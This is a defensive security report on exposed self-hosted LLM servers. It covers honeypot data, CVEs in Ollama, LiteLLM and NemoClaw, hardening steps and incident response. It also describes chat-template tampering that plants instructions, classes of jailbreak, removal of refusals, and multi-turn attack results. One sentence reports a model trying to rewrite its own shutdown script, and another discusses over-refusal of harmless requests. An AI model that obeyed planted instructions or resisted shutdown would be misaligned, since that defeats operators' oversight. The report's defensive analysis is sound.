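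Zenity Labs says that its sensors blocked the attempt in the auction case. The company's general overview, *Proof Over Prediction*, describes the incident less carefully, as evidence that criminals use exposed servers to attack third parties. It also explains that Zenity builds its detection products from what the honeypots catch. Sysdig and Symantec sell security products too, and all three companies naturally publish their most striking cases.

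These cases are a tiny part of the traffic. Most of the more than 127,000 requests that Symantec's decoy logged were reconnaissance, attempts to use stolen access keys, or searches for configuration files. In 84 days, Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use their decoys to attack a third party. Ollure's inability to reason may explain this, but operators in the Zenity cases typically sent everything after getting an answer to a greeting. Such use is probably still uncommon, but no honeypot study gives a rate for it.

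### When the user of a free model leaks the data

People who use an unknown model server can lose their own data. At the end of August 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center reported that one of its researchers had set up a decoy that posed as an Ollama server with a few ordinary models. After scanners found it, people began connecting and asking for models it had never offered. Ullrich (2026), in *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026*, infers that someone had found the server and advertised it to customers as a leading commercial model. According to Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026), the decoy ended up in directories of "free" model services.

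One person connected to the decoy with a coding agent, a program that reads and edits software on its user's computer. According to OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a summary of the SANS report, the agent sent the decoy the session history, output from the user's file system, the folders he was working in and the tools available on his machine. No injection or jailbreak was involved. A coding agent sends this kind of material to whatever model it uses, because the model needs it to do the work.

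A server's replies can also do harm. The agent runs the tools that the model requests, so whoever controls the server can send the agent their own requests. Ullrich warns that a hostile server could get an agent to execute arbitrary commands, and he compares the danger to the malware that used to come with pirated games. The user had no way of knowing who ran the SANS decoy. It belonged to a researcher and did not try this, so the word "malicious" in Security Arsenal's title is an overstatement.

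Intruders also expose their own information by mistake. The third operator in the Zenity Labs cases sent his username on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and the researchers used it to trace him. Zenity's overview mentions a group that had run out of paid credits and was using one of the decoys as a backup for a system of several agents. Another user exposed the history of his software project and his scanning scripts.

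Other honeypot data hint at the same trade in relabelled servers. Elzer and colleagues found 172 system prompts that told the model to pretend to be Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, both stronger models. A reseller would do this to pass off a small model as an expensive one. Some of Lenhard's visitors asked for the model's real name and told it not to repeat the name they had supplied, which looks like a buyer or a reseller checking the model. Both readings are guesses, since neither honeypot could show who sent the requests.

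The hypothetical law firm would face this risk if a lawyer connected a document assistant to a free model from one of these directories because the firm's server was slow. Each question would then send passages from client files to a stranger, even if the firm's own server were secure.

### Damage on real servers

A decoy holds bait at most, not real client files, so researchers can see an intruder reach for data but can't measure what real owners lose. Sekoia, another security company, ran a decoy of Flowise, a platform for building AI agents. One intruder stole the decoy's credentials and tried to misuse its agent.

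There is less evidence from real machines. Fishbein's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* reports that a scan of about 4,500 hosts found 14 servers running LocalAI, an alternative to Ollama, with model names that intruders had apparently added in March and April 2026. The names matched the templates of a public scanning tool, and the same small Italian-language model appeared on every affected host, probably to test whether the intrusion had worked. Like the traces in Rapid7's scan, the names show that somebody changed the server, but not what else the intruder did.

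An intruder who mined cryptocurrency on a rented cloud machine running an AI gateway may not have used the model at all. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reports that outside addresses made many attempts to connect to the machine's remote-login service before the mining started. Darktrace could not confirm that any of them succeeded but considers this a plausible way in. An intruder could use the same method on a server with no AI.

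The largest known losses come from stolen access to paid cloud services. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, according to Mandiant (Google's incident-response business) and the Google Threat Intelligence Group. Sysdig's worst-case estimate in 2024 was $46,000 a day. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) puts the largest bills at up to $1 million.

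These figures don't apply to a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machine. The firm pays no fee for each request, so an intruder who uses the model adds to its electricity use and slows the model for its staff. But if the server is signed in to a cloud-model account, or a gateway holds keys to commercial services, an intruder's requests can produce the same kind of per-request charges.

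None of these incidents on real machines involved a documented theft of confidential files through a self-hosted model, though some thefts may have gone unreported. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter from January 2026, noted that breaches of AI systems can stay out of public view and that people share accounts of them in private forums.

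## Disclosed software flaws and the settings that close them

A bug in the program that serves a model can expose other people's conversations to a stranger. Safety training and filters cannot prevent this, because the leak does not involve the model. The four flaws below are all listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Two are in Ollama, one is in NemoClaw (NVIDIA's tool for installing an AI agent), and one is in the AI gateway LiteLLM.

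| Flaw | Class | What could leak or change | Affected versions | Fixed in | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-37032, Ollama | Path traversal (the server follows a file path out of its own folder) | Files on the machine | Before 0.1.34 | 0.1.34 | Traces of a similar technique on 55 servers, success unknown |
| CVE-2026-7482, Ollama | Out-of-bounds read (the server reads past the end of its data) | Conversations, system prompts, access keys | Before 0.17.1 | 0.17.1 | None recorded on 4 May 2026 |
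| CVE-2026-65105, NemoClaw for Linux | Missing login | System prompts, the model's chat template | 0 to 0.0.25 | A code change associated with 0.0.25 | None recorded |
| CVE-2026-42271, LiteLLM | Command injection (outsiders' input runs as a command) | Anything the gateway program can read | 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 | 1.83.7 | Confirmed, June 2026 |

### Reading the server's memory

A running inference server keeps its current requests, its settings and often some access keys in memory. CVE-2026-7482 let anyone who could reach an Ollama server read part of that memory without logging in. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the advisory from the security company that found the flaw, lists user messages, system prompts and environment variables among the data at risk. It also warns developers who run coding agents through Ollama, because an agent's requests contain the files it has opened.

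This weakens one reassurance about the hypothetical law firm, that a stranger who reaches Ollama cannot open the client files. He may still read passages from them, because the front end copies those passages into its requests, and they sit in Ollama's memory along with the lawyers' questions and the earlier turns of each conversation. He gets only what happens to be in the exposed part of memory, which is unlikely to include documents that nobody has asked about recently.

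The CVE record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.1 out of 10. It includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack. CISA made that assessment about 70 minutes after the record appeared, so it is weak evidence of whether attackers exploited the flaw in the following months. A forecast from 10 May put the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days at about 0.1%, which looks low for a flaw that attackers can exploit without a password.

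The record lists 25 February as the date the flaw became public, but the record itself appeared only on 4 May. Operators who waited for an official warning before updating were therefore exposed for 68 days longer than those who routinely installed new versions. Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers face the internet, more than ten times the number scanners detect on a single day.

The older Ollama flaw, CVE-2024-37032, is known as Probllama. Cornelißen compares it to the technique behind the encoded file paths that Rapid7 found in some model lists. Any version of Ollama recent enough to have the memory fix also has the fix for Probllama.

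### Instructions inside the chat template

An application sends a list of messages, which the chat template converts into one continuous text for the model. The template marks where the operator's instructions, the user's question and the model's earlier replies begin and end, and it inserts the descriptions of any tools. It is stored with the model on the inference server, and the application never receives the converted text.

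Someone who can alter the template can add instructions to every conversation. In *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, Itach and Luz (2026) compared this with changing the default system prompt stored with a model. Changing the stored prompt had no effect on the agent they attacked, because the agent's own system prompt replaced it. Altering the template worked because Ollama applies the template after the application's system prompt arrives, so the added text becomes part of that prompt.

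At the law firm, the altered template would add a sentence to the usual system prompt after the front end sends it, perhaps an instruction to recommend a particular contract clause. The model would receive the prompt and the added sentence as the operator's instructions. The front end's records would show only the original system prompt and a plausible answer.

A tampered template affects every user and program that uses the model until somebody replaces it, whereas an instruction hidden in a document affects only the conversations in which the model reads that document. The model's name and size stay the same, and tools and formatting keep working if the rest of the template is left intact.

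Itach and Luz tested this by giving an agent the same simple prompt before and after they changed the template. The second answer contained a marker they had planted. They list more serious possibilities, such as code with hidden security holes or files sent to an outside address, but a test with a harmless marker doesn't measure how often a model would obey instructions to do those things.

A networking decision in NemoClaw let them reach the template. NemoClaw runs an agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, which limits what the agent can do to the computer, while Ollama runs outside it. The sandbox could not connect to Ollama while Ollama accepted only local connections, so NemoClaw made Ollama listen on all the computer's network connections. However, its installer displayed Ollama's location as "localhost", the name for the computer itself.

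Any device on the same network could then send Ollama commands without a login. Ollama also skips its host name check when it listens beyond the local address. That check rejects requests that arrive under an unfamiliar host name, which stops a web page from using a visitor's browser to reach the model server on the visitor's own machine. Without it, a single visit to a hostile page was enough for the page to alter the model through DNS rebinding, a long-known technique.

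NVIDIA scored the flaw at 8.1 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, which probably understates it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026) reproduces the rating, which lists a high impact on confidentiality and availability but none on integrity. That would mean an attacker could change nothing. CVSS adds one term for ease of attack and one for impact, then rounds up, so 2.84 and 5.18 give 8.1. If the impact on integrity is also high, the impact term rises to 5.87 and the score to 8.8. The rating is also for an attacker on the same local network who needs nothing from the user, so NVIDIA seems to have scored only direct connections and left out attacks through a web page.

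An installation's version number may not show whether it has the fix. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's bulletin lists version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed. The article advises operators to check for the code change itself.

NVIDIA tightened the design in stages. In version 0.0.35, according to NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server*, Ollama on Linux and Mac computers listened only locally, behind a proxy that required a secret token. Anyone could still read the list of models without the token, and one Windows setup opened Ollama on every network connection with no proxy. The setup described in NVIDIA's newer *Set Up Ollama* closes both gaps. From version 0.0.106, according to NVIDIA, the proxy also rejects by default any Ollama server that listens more widely. On Linux and Mac, NemoClaw now requires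 Ollama 0.32.9 or later because older versions can garble tool calls, and those later versions also include the memory fix.

### Attacks on the gateway

LiteLLM stores a company's API keys for commercial models, issues its own keys to staff and routes each request to a model, which can be self-hosted.

Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway and thinks the intruders probably combined two flaws, though it has not confirmed this. CVE-2026-42271 let a logged-in user run commands on the gateway's machine. CVE-2026-48710, in the Starlette web framework, could let an outsider get past the login.

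The intruders copied access keys and passwords from the gateway's environment variables. One variable contained the address and password of the gateway's database, which ran on a separate cloud service, and the intruders used them to extract records of models and staff keys. They also prepared the machine for cryptocurrency mining, ran commands to remove rival miners' software, and added their own login key so they could return.

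The official severity scores understate this danger because each covers only one flaw. According to the security company Brandefense, the two flaws score 8.8 and 6.5, but together they can give a stranger full control without a password. An operator who patches only flaws that score above 7 would leave the second one open. CISA added the LiteLLM flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June 2026. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* provides independent evidence from 90 days of decoy records collected by the security company Wiz, which show LiteLLM exploitation and attempts to take credentials from running AI systems.

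Another of Microsoft's cases, closer to the law firm's set-up, involved RAGFlow, a program that processes documents and searches them for a model. The intruders changed RAGFlow's start-up code so that it sent them every model-provider key an administrator entered from then on, including any replacement for a stolen key. Microsoft could not establish which flaw they had used, and it reports stolen keys but no stolen documents.

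In a third case, intruders broke into Kestra, a workflow automation program with access to the system that managed all the containers on its machine. (A container is a package that keeps one program separate from others.) The intruders used this access to read the other containers' settings, which often include passwords.

### Leaks between users

The Ollama memory flaw could expose one user's conversation to another user, because a shared server handles both users' conversations in the same process. Conversations can also leak without a memory bug.

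In 2025 the security company UpGuard found llama.cpp servers where strangers could read the prompts being processed. Many of these prompts came from sexual role-play. The servers' operators had left a monitoring function that reported on each request in progress open to the internet. Newer versions of llama.cpp leave the text of prompts out of these reports unless the operator turns on a debugging option.

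Shared caches leak much less information. To save computation, vLLM and similar programs keep the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. The reply to the second prompt then starts slightly sooner, so a user can time replies to test a guess about how someone else's recent prompt began. vLLM 0.9.0 added a way to separate users' caches, but the application has to specify which users to separate.

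This is a small risk for the law firm. All its prompts begin with the same system prompt, which isn't secret from the staff, and the passages from client files come after it. A curious colleague would have to guess a passage's exact wording. The risk would be greater if outsiders used a public chat page and the confidential part of the prompt had only a few likely values, such as the names of two possible buyers of a company.

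### What is open by default

A normal Ollama installation listens by default on 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same computer can reach. Ollama's documentation and the CVE record both give this address. Cyera's advisory states that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, but Cyera may have had in mind Ollama's Docker package, which has a different default.

Docker is a program for running software in containers. Cornelißen points out that the example command in Ollama's Docker instructions publishes Ollama's port, which by default makes it reachable from outside the machine. Someone who copies the command can therefore expose a server to the internet without changing Ollama's listening address. The ufw firewall, common on Linux servers, doesn't block this traffic because Docker routes it around ufw's rules. Publishing the port only on 127.0.0.1 prevents this exposure, but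 it requires Docker 28.0.0 or later to be fully effective, because in earlier versions other machines on the same local network segment could still reach the port.

Ollama's documentation confirms that the local interface requires no login, and several ways of enabling remote access do not add one. According to Cornelißen, Ollama's published examples for the web server nginx and two tunnelling services only forward requests, so operators have to add a login themselves.

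An operator can check for exposure by requesting the server's list of models from a different network, such as a phone connection. If the server returns a list, even an empty one, it is open. If the request times out, Cornelißen advises also checking other ports, IPv6 addresses, domain names and tunnels, and remembering any rented server a colleague set up for testing.

### Closing the law firm's server

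The firm's front end runs on the same rented machine as Ollama, so Ollama can listen only on the local address. Strangers then cannot reach it to exploit its flaws, known or unknown. If the two programs run in separate containers, a private network between them gives the same protection without publishing Ollama's port.

The lawyers still need to reach the chat page from their offices and homes. The firm can have them connect through a virtual private network (VPN) or an authenticating reverse proxy, a program that sits in front of the page and forwards requests only from users who have logged in. Either would keep strangers away from the front end and its bugs, but wouldn't stop an instruction hidden in an incoming contract or a thief with a lawyer's password.

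If another computer needs to use Ollama directly, the proxy can allow requests for text and block the functions that create, copy, download, upload and delete models. The CVE record for the memory flaw recommends requiring a login for the functions that create and upload models until the operator can update. Keeping that requirement permanently would make sense, because lawyers never need these functions and an administrator can use them on the machine itself. With the functions blocked, malicious software on a lawyer's laptop could still send questions to the model but could not change its template.

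Restricting outgoing connections (egress filtering) limits the damage from an intrusion because stolen data has to leave the machine. The CVE record recommends it for this reason. The attackers in Microsoft's LiteLLM case tried several programs in turn to send data out, so blocking one program is not enough. Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those to a short list of necessary addresses. It also recommends logging domain name (DNS) lookups, since intruders can hide small amounts of data in them.

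Such a filter conflicts with the firm's email tool, which has to send messages. But the tool is part of the front end, and the firm can enforce separate rules for the front end and Ollama if they run in separate containers. Ollama needs no outgoing connections once its models are installed, and the front end needs little beyond the mail server.

The filter should also cover addresses inside the firm's own network. Ollama's download function contacts any address a caller supplies, including internal machines the caller could not reach directly. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports that decoys recorded people testing for this behavior over three weeks in spring 2026.

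A downloaded model normally comes with its own chat template, so its source matters. The firm should download from a source it trusts and keep a copy of the template for comparison, as eSecurity Planet suggests. It should save that copy at installation, because one saved after an intruder has altered the template would be useless.

The firm can limit the damage from stolen credentials by storing them separately. The mailbox password should be stored with the front end, where a memory leak in Ollama cannot expose it. Microsoft advises against storing keys in environment variables, which the LiteLLM attackers read first, and prefers a dedicated secrets store. It also recommends giving each team its own gateway key with a spending limit. Separate team keys with spending limits are unnecessary for a dozen lawyers with one local model, but they would become worthwhile if the firm added a commercial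 model.

If the firm uses only local models, it can turn off Ollama's cloud features, including web search, by setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` and restarting Ollama. This prevents a stranger from running up charges on a signed-in account, and a lawyer from sending client material to Ollama's data centres by choosing a cloud model by mistake.

Updates would have closed each of the flaws above, but an update can also contain malicious code. Brandefense reports that LiteLLM 1.107.0 shipped in October 2026 with code that stole credentials. An operator who installs every release within the hour would have been among the first victims, but waiting months leaves old flaws open. A reasonable compromise is to install security fixes within days, after checking that nobody has reported the release as tampered with. Software can also verify what it downloads. On Linux, for example, NemoClaw runs the Ollama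 installer only if it matches a known digital fingerprint. This would catch a file altered in transit, but not a malicious release whose fingerprint the publisher had approved.

Ollama's own log lists requests but not their content, and an intruder who takes over the machine can alter it, so the firm also needs records from the proxy and the network filter. The useful entries are attempts to manage models, unexpected outgoing connections and changes to the model list. Microsoft suggests monitoring gateways for cases where the model-serving program starts a command shell, which it rarely needs to do. The firm should probably leave the text of prompts out of these logs, because including it would create a second store of client secrets.

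Someone who knows servers can do most of this in a day or two. Binding the server to localhost comes first because it removes the most danger for the least effort. Updates and the egress filter come next because they still give some protection if somebody reopens the port by mistake.

### After a suspected intrusion

If the firm's administrator finds an unfamiliar name in the model list, Cornelißen suggests first asking whether a colleague installed it. If nobody can explain the entry, Rapid7 advises treating the whole server as compromised.

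The administrator should disconnect the server from the network and save the evidence before deleting anything. Cornelißen recommends saving the model list, the logs and, if possible, a copy of the disk. The templates of all installed models should also be saved, because a difference from the original may be the only sign of tampering. It helps to leave the machine on until a specialist has looked at it, because turning it off erases its memory.

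The firm then has to use a clean device to replace every password and key in the server's settings and in any file an intruder could have read. If the server was signed in to an Ollama account, the firm should revoke the server's key and check the account for unfamiliar use. It should cancel all the old keys at once but, given the RAGFlow case, enter new ones only on a rebuilt server, in case the old server is still sending keys to someone.

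The firm should build a new server rather than just delete the strange model, because the intruders may have left other ways back in. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the intruders had left a login key, scheduled tasks and files protected against deletion, any of which could have let them return. The firm should also download the software and models again from their original sources, and check old configuration files before reusing them.

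The search then has to extend to every system the server could reach. For the law firm, that means the mailbox, the client files and any database, including their access logs from the days before the discovery. An intruder who found the mail password might have used it from another machine, leaving no trace on the model server.

By then, the firm may already face a legal deadline for reporting the breach. Where the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) requires a report to the authorities, the firm generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to report what it knows, and it can supply details later. Lawyers' duties of confidentiality, which differ between countries, may also require the firm to tell its clients. If a stranger created a model on a server running a version of Ollama older than 0.17.1 and uploaded that model elsewhere, the firm may have to tell clients that it doesn't know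 whether the memory the stranger read contained their documents.

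## Jailbreak tests on open-weight models

In recent tests, some open-weight models resisted every jailbreak that researchers tried, while jailbreaks worked on others almost every time. For most exposed servers, though, leaked data and misused tools are more dangerous than the forbidden text a jailbreak produces.

### How refusal works and fails

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it further on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns to associate features of these requests with refusal. Some of these features are signs of harm, but others just happened to be in the training examples, so the model also refuses some harmless requests. For this reason, it might refuse a criminal lawyer at the hypothetical law firm who asks about sentences for drug offences.

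Safety training makes a language model very likely to refuse certain requests, but does not guarantee that it will. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities, and rephrasing a request can change those probabilities. An access rule, such as a file server's check on who is asking, gives the same result however the request is phrased.

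Researchers call this training shallow because an attack can often bypass it by affecting only the first few tokens of the reply. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews evidence that refusal also depends on a small part of the model. One study it cites traced safety behavior in Llama models to 50 attention heads, components that relate parts of a text to each other. Another found that 5% of a model's neurons accounted for over 90% of the safety effect.

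Even without a jailbreak, models differ widely in how often they answer harmful requests safely. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested six small models with plain harmful requests and used another model to judge the replies. Qwen-7B-Chat answered safely every time, while DeepSeek-7B-Chat did so 55% of the time. Pangu-Embedded-7B's rate of safe answers fell from 99.8% to 75% when it reasoned in steps before answering.

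Most public jailbreaks belong to one of four classes, which attackers often combine:

- Role-play and false context present a forbidden request as fiction, research or authorised work.
- Disguised wording puts the request in a form that the safety training did not cover.
- Many-turn persuasion starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one over a conversation.
- Automated search uses a program to test many inputs and keep the ones that come closest to working.

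### What open weights change

An attacker can practise unnoticed on a downloaded copy of the law firm's model, so the firm might see only the final, successful attempt. A jailbreak that works on the copy may still fail on the firm's system, because the front end adds a system prompt and passages from documents that the attacker hasn't seen.

The attacker can also retrain the copy to remove its refusals. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) notes that even well-meant retraining can weaken a model's safety behavior. Developers are working on models that resist such changes, but the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls the available techniques immature.

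Most people who want a model without refusals can download one. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that were connected with removing safeguards. Original uncensored models made up 3,471 of them, and 8,164 held compressed versions for ordinary computers. The rest held merged models and training data. The figures are approximate because a language model sorted the repositories, but they show why deleting an original achieves little once other people have republished it.

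A developer can't withdraw or repair a model that people have downloaded. Chinese developer DeepSeek accounts for this in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights. Before releasing weights, it will test the model without the filters that run on its own servers, since those filters don't come with the download.

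An evaluation by the safety organisation Concordia AI a week earlier suggests how much such filters can matter. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. That behavior isn't a jailbreak, but the comparison is relevant because a self-hosted copy runs without those safeguards. DeepSeek's planned test, as ChinaTechNews describes it, also leaves the model's trained refusals in place, although anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

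Removing refusals from a private copy of a model doesn't remove them from the law firm's own model. The private copy gives its owner unrestricted text, but it has no access to the firm's documents or email account. To get anything that belongs to the firm, an attacker has to reach the firm's system, where logins, filters and limits on tools can still stop him.

### Government tests of Chinese models

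The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, so the results apply to self-hosted copies.

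The US commerce secretary presented the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", which is a reason to look for independent evidence. The research group FAR.AI provided some in May 2026 with *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain harmful request the researchers sent, but their three attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject area. One of the attacks was a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged.

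Struppek and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used. They tested through DeepSeek's own service. A self-hosted copy would probably resist the attacks no better, because it lacks any filters DeepSeek applies there. Two of the three attacks required control over more than the user's message. A caller of an open inference server has that control, but a visitor to a public chat page normally doesn't.

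The next major CAISI test gave a more favorable result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) examined what was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent them first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against that model. Other models graded the replies.

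GLM-5.2 complied with few of the requests either way, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But thirty requests is a small sample. Even if a model refused all 30, its true compliance rate on similar requests could be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence.

GLM-5.2 also refused only when a request's purpose was openly malicious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on browser software, with up to 300 steps for each, and it never refused. That month, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI reported similar results for another Chinese model in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or break into a simulated network.

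CAISI tested the Chinese models without added filters, as a self-hoster would normally run them, but tested the American closed models with their providers' filters on, so differences between the two groups partly reflect those filters. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on misuse because it left the models' trained refusals in place.

Tests with well-known public attacks can make models look much safer. The cloud company Ubicloud reports that three of the four models it tested refused 96% to 99% of requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and resisted every attack Ubicloud tried from another public collection. Developers have had plenty of time to train against these collections, so a high score may be a poor guide to how well a model resists a new attack.

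### Cisco's multi-turn tests

Most of these tests judge a model's reply to a single message. Chang, Conley and colleagues at the network company Cisco also tested whole conversations in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025). They sent each of eight open-weight models 1,024 single prompts from a private collection. For the conversations, they defined 96 malicious goals and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, both to write the attacker's messages and to judge success. Conversations usually lasted five to ten turns.

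| Model | Success with one prompt | Success over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average success rate rose from 13% with one prompt to 64% over a conversation. Cisco describes the increase as two- to tenfold, but in its figures the increase ranges from 1.7-fold for Gemma to 8.5-fold for Phi-4. Success depended much more on the model than on the style of persuasion. Each of the five styles tested worked 89% to 95% of the time against Mistral Large 2, and at most 33% of the time against Gemma.

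Cisco attributes Gemma's low rate to Google's emphasis on safety. That may be part of the reason, but Gemma was also by far the smallest model in the test. A model with a billion parameters may lose track of a long conversation or fail to produce anything harmful enough to count. Its single-prompt rate was above average, which doesn't suggest unusually strong refusals.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. Cisco reports 499 conversations across all the models, or about 62 for each if it divided them evenly. Each conversation would then change a model's rate by 1.6 percentage points, which is too coarse to produce many of the published rates. Cisco probably scored several attempts within each conversation or ran more conversations than it reports. It warns that its judge may have made mistakes in both directions, and it also sells products that protect models against these attacks.

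Closed models have the same weakness. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 of them and found that the models ranked differently for safety under single prompts than under multi-turn attacks. Success rates ranged from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks and from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The study was larger than the first, with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*).

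The ranges for open and closed models overlap so much that a buyer can't judge a model's resistance to jailbreaks by whether its weights are public. F5, another security vendor, draws the same conclusion from its own ranking. Published weights matter because anyone with a copy can alter them, but neither Cisco study tested altered models.

### Compressed models

Most of these tests used models at or near full precision, but most exposed servers run compressed ones. This compression, called quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits than the usual 16 so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. SentinelLABS found that 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantizations it observed on exposed Ollama hosts and that one format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of hosts.

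Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested Q4_K_M and seven other formats. He gave the same harmful requests to compressed versions of six models and to their less compressed originals, then used a language model to judge the responses. The first six formats in the table below are the kind that Ollama and llama.cpp use. AWQ and GPTQ are two other 4-bit methods, often used with vLLM.

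| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 |

In Kadadekar's tests, Q4_K_M, the most common format on exposed hosts, changed refusals very little. One of the six Q4_K_M versions still failed the study's wider safety checks, and Kadadekar advises testing each model separately. His largest models had about 7 billion parameters, and he used only single messages in English.

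AWQ and GPTQ compression reduced safety the most, and ordinary quality checks often missed the loss. With GPTQ, Llama 3.2 1B lost 68 points on the direct refusal test while a standard measure of text quality improved, so an operator who checked only text quality would have approved the compressed model.

The method of counting refusals can also affect the results more than compression does. For Mistral 7B in Q4_K_M, the results from a search for typical refusal phrases and from the judge model differed by 65 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on about 90% of 11,470 answers, so the judge models' results are probably more reliable.

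Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found a less regular pattern in two small Qwen3 models. The larger one, with 4 billion parameters, fulfilled 14.7% of unsafe requests at full precision. A simple 4-bit format raised this to 19%, but AWQ, another 4-bit format, lowered it to 11%. With 300 requests per format, chance could explain differences of this size.

The compliance rate of the smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, rose from 57% to 78% in the simple 4-bit format. However, 42% of its answers in that format were repetitive nonsense, compared with 3% at full precision, so much of the increase may have occurred because the model was too broken to form a refusal.

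*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) found larger differences between models. When compressed to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-1.5B and IBM's Granite resisted every jailbreak, while Phi-3.5-mini resisted only 20% to 30% whether compressed or not. The 4-bit results for the other models are also multiples of ten, which suggests that the test used few prompts. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds the evidence on compressing an already trained model inconclusive.

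For someone running Ollama with a common 4-bit model, the choice of model probably affects refusals more than the compression does. This no longer holds below 4 bits or for AWQ or GPTQ versions that nobody has tested for safety.

### How repeated tries add up

A low success rate offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of the results of the others. All *k* tries then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

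An attacker with a 2% chance of success per try has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, because the probability that all 100 fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is 18% with ten tries and slightly more than half with 35.

A model nearly always refuses some requests and nearly always answers others, so real attempts are not independent. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) builds this expectation into its statistics before testing a model on 100 harmful prompts. When the average success rate is 2%, someone who repeats one request may therefore succeed almost every time or almost never, depending on the request.

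| What produces the 2% average | Chance of success on one randomly chosen request after 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance on each try | 87% |
| One request in ten has a 20% chance on each try, and the rest have none | 10% |
| One request in 50 always succeeds, and the rest never do | 2% |

Cisco's single-prompt test sent each of its 1,024 prompts only once, so it can't show which of these cases is closest to the truth. Chang and colleagues propose sending each prompt three or five times in future work. If an operator has set the model to always choose the most likely token, repeating a refused prompt exactly will normally give the same refusal.

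Attackers can also do better than the formula implies, because they change the wording after a refusal and learn from each reply, as the attacking model did in Cisco's conversations. CAISI's choice of the best of 30 jailbreaks similarly reflects that an attacker needs only one that works.

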